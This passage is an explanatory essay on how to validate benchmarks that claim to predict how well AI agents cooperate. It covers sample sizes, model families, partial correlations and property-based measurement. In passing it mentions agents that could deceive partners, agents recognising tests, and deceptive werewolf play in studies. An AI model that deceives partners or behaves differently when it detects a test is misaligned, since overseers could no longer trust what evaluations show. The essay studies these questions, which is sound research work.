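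Fixing flaws in a benchmark may not make it better at predicting performance on other tasks either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared four tests of common sense with versions that researchers had filtered or paraphrased to remove flaws, and measured how well each version predicted the performance of 23 language models on eight other tasks. The revisions did not reliably improve the predictions, and one made them worse. Scores on the original WinoGrande test correlated at 0.88 with scores on a task about false beliefs, but scores on the paraphrased version correlated at only 0.35.

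### Designing the study

Suppose researchers want to know whether a cooperation benchmark can identify AI agents that would work well with a colleague on a joint report, like the one Ruth and Daniel owe their client. They first have to specify the kind of report, such as one that two people write for a client in under two weeks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that even using a benchmark score to predict performance on new data of the same kind requires assumptions that researchers should state. Using a game score to predict how an agent will work in an office requires more assumptions.

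The researchers then draw past reports at random from the records of many firms, and give each agent the same starting material the original writers had. Records don't contain a colleague's reactions to a new agent, so each agent works with a live partner. It should also work with several partners, because a good colleague can make up for a poor agent.

The outcome might be whether a client would accept the report and how many hours of correction it needs. The judges shouldn't know the benchmark scores. The methods for measuring the benchmark and the outcome should also differ as much as possible. If the same language model graded both, any stylistic bias in its grading would affect both scores and create a correlation unrelated to cooperation. Gevers and Daelemans scored both their benchmarks and their eight other tasks as multiple-choice questions. This made the comparison uniform, but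 it may have made the benchmarks look more predictive than they would be for open-ended work.

Finally, the researchers should write down what would count as success before they see any results. Zhu (2026) did this in *One Capability or Many?*, a study of a public leaderboard. One hypothesis required a statistic to fall by at least 15 percentage points, and when it fell by 14.9, Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed.

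### How many agents?

Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between eight models' general capability and how well groups of each model shared information. They concluded that capability does not predict cooperation, but eight models are too few to support this.

The usual way to calculate the uncertainty of a correlation r from n independent agents is to convert it to another scale:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

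For r = 0.16, z is 0.161. With eight models, the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.447, so the 95% interval for z is 0.161 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −0.715 to 1.038. That corresponds to correlations from about −0.61 to 0.78. The result is therefore compatible with a strong tendency for more capable models to cooperate either better or worse, or with no relationship.

The same scale shows how many agents a study needs. For an 80% chance of finding a true correlation statistically significant at the 5% level, the number is:

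n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)²

A true correlation of 0.3 has a z of 0.310, which gives 3 + 82 = 85 agents.

| True correlation | Independent agents needed |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | about 400 |
| 0.2 | about 194 |
| 0.3 | about 85 |
| 0.5 | about 29 |

The top row uses the average correlation between people's choices in laboratory games and their behaviour in the field. If a benchmark for AI agents predicted no better than that, few studies could detect the correlation. Even a study of 85 agents that found a correlation of 0.3 would leave a good deal of uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.48.

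### Models from the same family

The formula assumes that the agents are independent, but language models often aren't. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and some are versions of the same original model. If one of them keeps its promises in both the benchmark and the office, related models probably will too, so testing them adds little information.

To correct roughly for similarity within model families, researchers can divide the number of models by 1 + (m − 1) × a × b, where m is the number of models in each family, and a and b are the shares of the variation in the benchmark and in the outcome that lie between families. Suppose they test 84 models from six families of 14, and both shares are 0.7. The divisor is 1 + 13 × 0.49 = 7.4, so the 84 models provide about as much evidence as 11 independent ones. If the 84 came from 42 families of two, they would provide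 about as much as 56. The researchers would therefore learn more by adding a model from a new family than by adding one from a family they had already tested.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) allowed for this problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by treating each model family as one unit when they calculated uncertainty. Their 53 models came from 31 families. Gevers and Daelemans had only six families, and they predicted each family's scores using a rule fitted to the other five. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

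For the task about false beliefs, predictions from model size and three tests unrelated to common sense had an R² of −0.28. Adding the common-sense scores raised it to 0.48. The common-sense scores also improved predictions for a task about physical events, but predictions for two of the eight tasks remained worse than guessing the average. Overall, the common-sense rankings were little help in choosing a model. Models moved by six places on average between those rankings and the task rankings, compared with 7.7 places if the 23 models were shuffled at random.

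Results can also go out of date. Developers replace their models within months, and may train the new ones on the benchmark or on tasks like it. Scores can also bunch together near the top until they no longer distinguish one model from another, which is why Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks. Some findings do last, and theirs were similar for models released before and after October 2024. But researchers can only find this out by checking, preferably by applying the old prediction rule, unchanged, to the next generation of models.

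Combining several generations of models provides more agents, but if cooperation scores and the quality of reports both rise from year to year, they will be correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated. Researchers can adjust for release date, or compare only models from the same few months, but then they have fewer families to study.

### Better than a general capability score

A cooperation benchmark is only worth running if it predicts something that a general test of ability doesn't. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of joint reports, and both have a correlation of 0.7 with general capability. The correlation that remains among equally capable agents, called the partial correlation, is:

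(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.01 / 0.51 = 0.02

The benchmark looked useful only because capable agents did well in both settings. An employer could have used the general test.

This example is realistic for language models, whose scores on different benchmarks are closely related. Zhu's leaderboard had 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid work. The average of the other eleven scores accounted for about 77% of the variation in scores on a work-like benchmark. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that the "capabilities" researchers extract statistically from many benchmarks are often stand-ins for model size.

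Gevers and Daelemans found many substantial correlations between common-sense scores and their other tasks. None was statistically significant after they controlled for model size, model family and scores on the unrelated tests, and corrected for the number of correlations they had calculated. With only 23 models, they could easily have missed a real effect, so this doesn't prove that the common-sense tests add nothing.

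*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* is the published study that comes closest to this design for cooperation. It tested 41 open models from 12 families in six games, then had teams of each model analyse data and write scientific reports. Most of the associations between games and reports remained after controlling for model size and three general benchmarks, but they were not all in the same direction.

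| Models that did more of this in a game | Accuracy of reports | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made an effort when the lowest effort set everyone's payoff | higher | lower | lower |
| Paid into a fund to avert a shared loss | higher | higher | lower |
| Paid into their group's pot | lower | higher | lower |
| Took from a shared resource | lower | higher | unclear |
| Took from it when others could punish them | higher | lower | higher |
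| Drew on a shared pool to improve their own work | lower | lower | lower |

Models that contributed more to their group's pot wrote less accurate and less complete reports. If one cooperative disposition lay behind all six games, their reports should have been better on every measure. The games may still be useful for prediction, but a buyer couldn't simply choose the model that cooperated most in them.

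Only the last behaviour in the table had results in the same direction on all three measures, and it isn't clearly uncooperative. In that game, ten players in two groups of five draw on the same pool, and each group has to produce at least 50 units. If every player draws 10, everyone gains 10. If every player draws 6, each group produces 54 and everyone gains 14. But if every player draws 5, each group produces only 23 and everyone loses what they drew, so drawing less helps the others only down to a draw of 6.

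The study's findings are also less certain than its 3,473 observations suggest. Each model had only one set of game scores, so the evidence about games comes entirely from differences between 41 models. The equation had eleven predictors that varied only between models and no term for other differences between the models, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

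Before researchers have data on behaviour outside a benchmark, they can learn something about it by comparing it with other tests. If it measures cooperation, its scores should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of cooperation (convergent evidence) and more weakly with scores on tests of different qualities (discriminant evidence). In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed collecting both kinds of evidence at once by measuring several qualities with several methods.

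For example, researchers could test promise-keeping and reasoning, each with a multiple-choice quiz and a shared project. The correlations in this table are invented.

| Tests compared | What they share | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise-keeping quiz and promise-keeping project | The quality | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Promise-keeping quiz and reasoning quiz | The method | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Promise-keeping quiz and reasoning project | Neither | 0.1 | 0.2 |

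The quiz is a useful predictor if agents that keep promises in it also keep them in the project, but not if it mostly identifies agents that are good at quizzes.

Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often had weak or even negative correlations with one another. In a subset of benchmarks with varied formats, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. They point out that weak correlations don't prove the tests are bad, since a concept like bias may cover several different things.

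One measure of bias, BBQ-accuracy, was more closely related to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. In a typical question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

Tests of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, did better, since they agreed with one another and not with tests of general ability. None of the 56 benchmarks was about cooperation, and all used single exchanges, so this study doesn't show whether cooperation benchmarks would do any better. Researchers could find out by running the same models through *CooperBench*, alem and the Concordia scenarios, along with solo tests of programming and planning.

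A good result would still not show that a benchmark predicts cooperation outside it. The London participants who were generous in one laboratory game tended to be generous in others, but not outside the laboratory. Zhu makes a similar point about his own tests, which compared benchmarks only with one another and so can't show whether the scores predict professional work.

### Measuring properties instead

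Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring separate properties that affect how well agents cooperate, instead of scoring agents on a whole scenario. Her list of 27 properties, which came out of a workshop, includes trustworthiness (whether an agent keeps commitments even at a cost), goal-directedness (whether it systematically pursues particular outcomes) and exploitability.

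The proposal involves two kinds of research. Some studies would establish how a property of agents affects what happens when they interact. In the experiment Tilli gives as an example, agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Other studies would measure to what extent a given agent has the property. Researchers could then combine the two kinds of results to predict how the agent will behave in a situation where nobody has tested it.

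Researchers could still use whole scenarios to test predictions about how agents with known properties will behave. For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma could test a theory about trustworthy agents without being used to measure trustworthiness.

Tilli gives several reasons to prefer this. Researchers can test a single property with many simple tasks, which makes it easier to see whether wording or reasoning ability is affecting the result. For some properties, they may also be able to write tasks that agents won't recognise as tests. And they can distinguish what an agent can do from what it tends to do, which matters because an agent that could deceive its partner but never does needs different safeguards from one that doesn't know how.

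Tilli is unsure how much depends on defining the properties correctly. If researchers overlook an important property or define it badly, their earlier work may become obsolete. Suppose they define trustworthiness as keeping promises, measure it in hundreds of tasks, and then discover that some agents keep every promise by making almost none. They would have to separate agents' willingness to make promises from whether they keep them, and repeat much of the work.

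The tests might also fail to distinguish the properties from one another. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of reasoning and benchmarks of knowledge ranked models similarly. Tests of trustworthiness and of concern for reputation, which is also on Tilli's list, might also rank models similarly, and researchers would need discriminant evidence to rule this out. Tešić and colleagues had a related difficulty when they profiled the abilities of the Melting Pot entries, because some demands always occurred together.

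### When properties combine

A more serious objection is that properties may have different effects together than they do separately. Suppose researchers measure how often shared projects succeed with four types of agent. The figures are invented.

| | Goal-directed | Not goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | 90% | 60% |
| **Untrustworthy** | 20% | 50% |

Pursuing goals persistently makes a trustworthy agent a better partner and an untrustworthy agent a worse one. Goal-directed agents and the others both succeed 55% of the time on average, so researchers who studied goal-directedness alone would conclude that it makes no difference, even though it changes every agent's success rate by 30 points. They could discover this by varying both properties together, but 27 properties form 351 pairs, and some effects may depend on three or more properties.

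There is some evidence of this problem in language models. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire to measure whether models tend to persuade others or accommodate them. The models then played Werewolf, in which the villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. When roles were assigned randomly, the more accommodating models won 54% to 57% of their games, and the more persuasive ones won 40% to 51%.

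When the researchers fixed the roles, the werewolves won 9 of 20 games in each of two line-ups with accommodating models as werewolves, but only 2 of 20 in each of two line-ups with persuasive ones. An accommodating manner seems to help honest players work together and dishonest ones avoid detection, so whether it helps the villagers depends on which side the agent is on. The evidence is limited because the line-ups also changed which models played the other roles, and the models differ in more than their manner.

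*Agents with Feelings?* (2026) assigned personality profiles to teams of agents that write and review code. The profile that worked best varied with the model and the task. Tilli anticipates part of the difficulty of predicting cooperation outside a benchmark, noting that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another.

### Comparing the two routes

| | Validating a whole benchmark | Measuring separate properties |
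|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Dozens of independent agents, tested on the benchmark and in the target domain | A sound test of each property, and experiments on how the properties affect outcomes |
| What happens when a new model appears | Researchers test it and check that the old relationship still holds | Researchers measure its properties and predict its behaviour |
| How it could fail | The relationship may not hold in other domains or for later models | A property may be missing, badly defined or altered by another |

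Validating a whole benchmark suits an employer with a particular job in mind. The employer doesn't need to know why the score predicts good reports, as long as it keeps doing so. But validating a benchmark on reports gives little evidence that it predicts how negotiations will go, and a new kind of work may have no records to sample situations from.

Measuring properties is more promising for such cases, because knowledge of causes can apply where nobody has yet collected data. But it takes more work than it first appears to, because the test for each property on the list is itself a benchmark that has to be validated. For example, researchers have to show that a test of trustworthiness predicts whether agents keep promises outside the test, and they need enough independent agents for that too.

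Researchers could test both methods on the same agents by recording two forecasts of how each agent will do on the sampled reports, one from the whole benchmark and one from its measured properties, and then comparing the forecasts with what the clients accept. Agents from families not used to develop either method would be the most informative.
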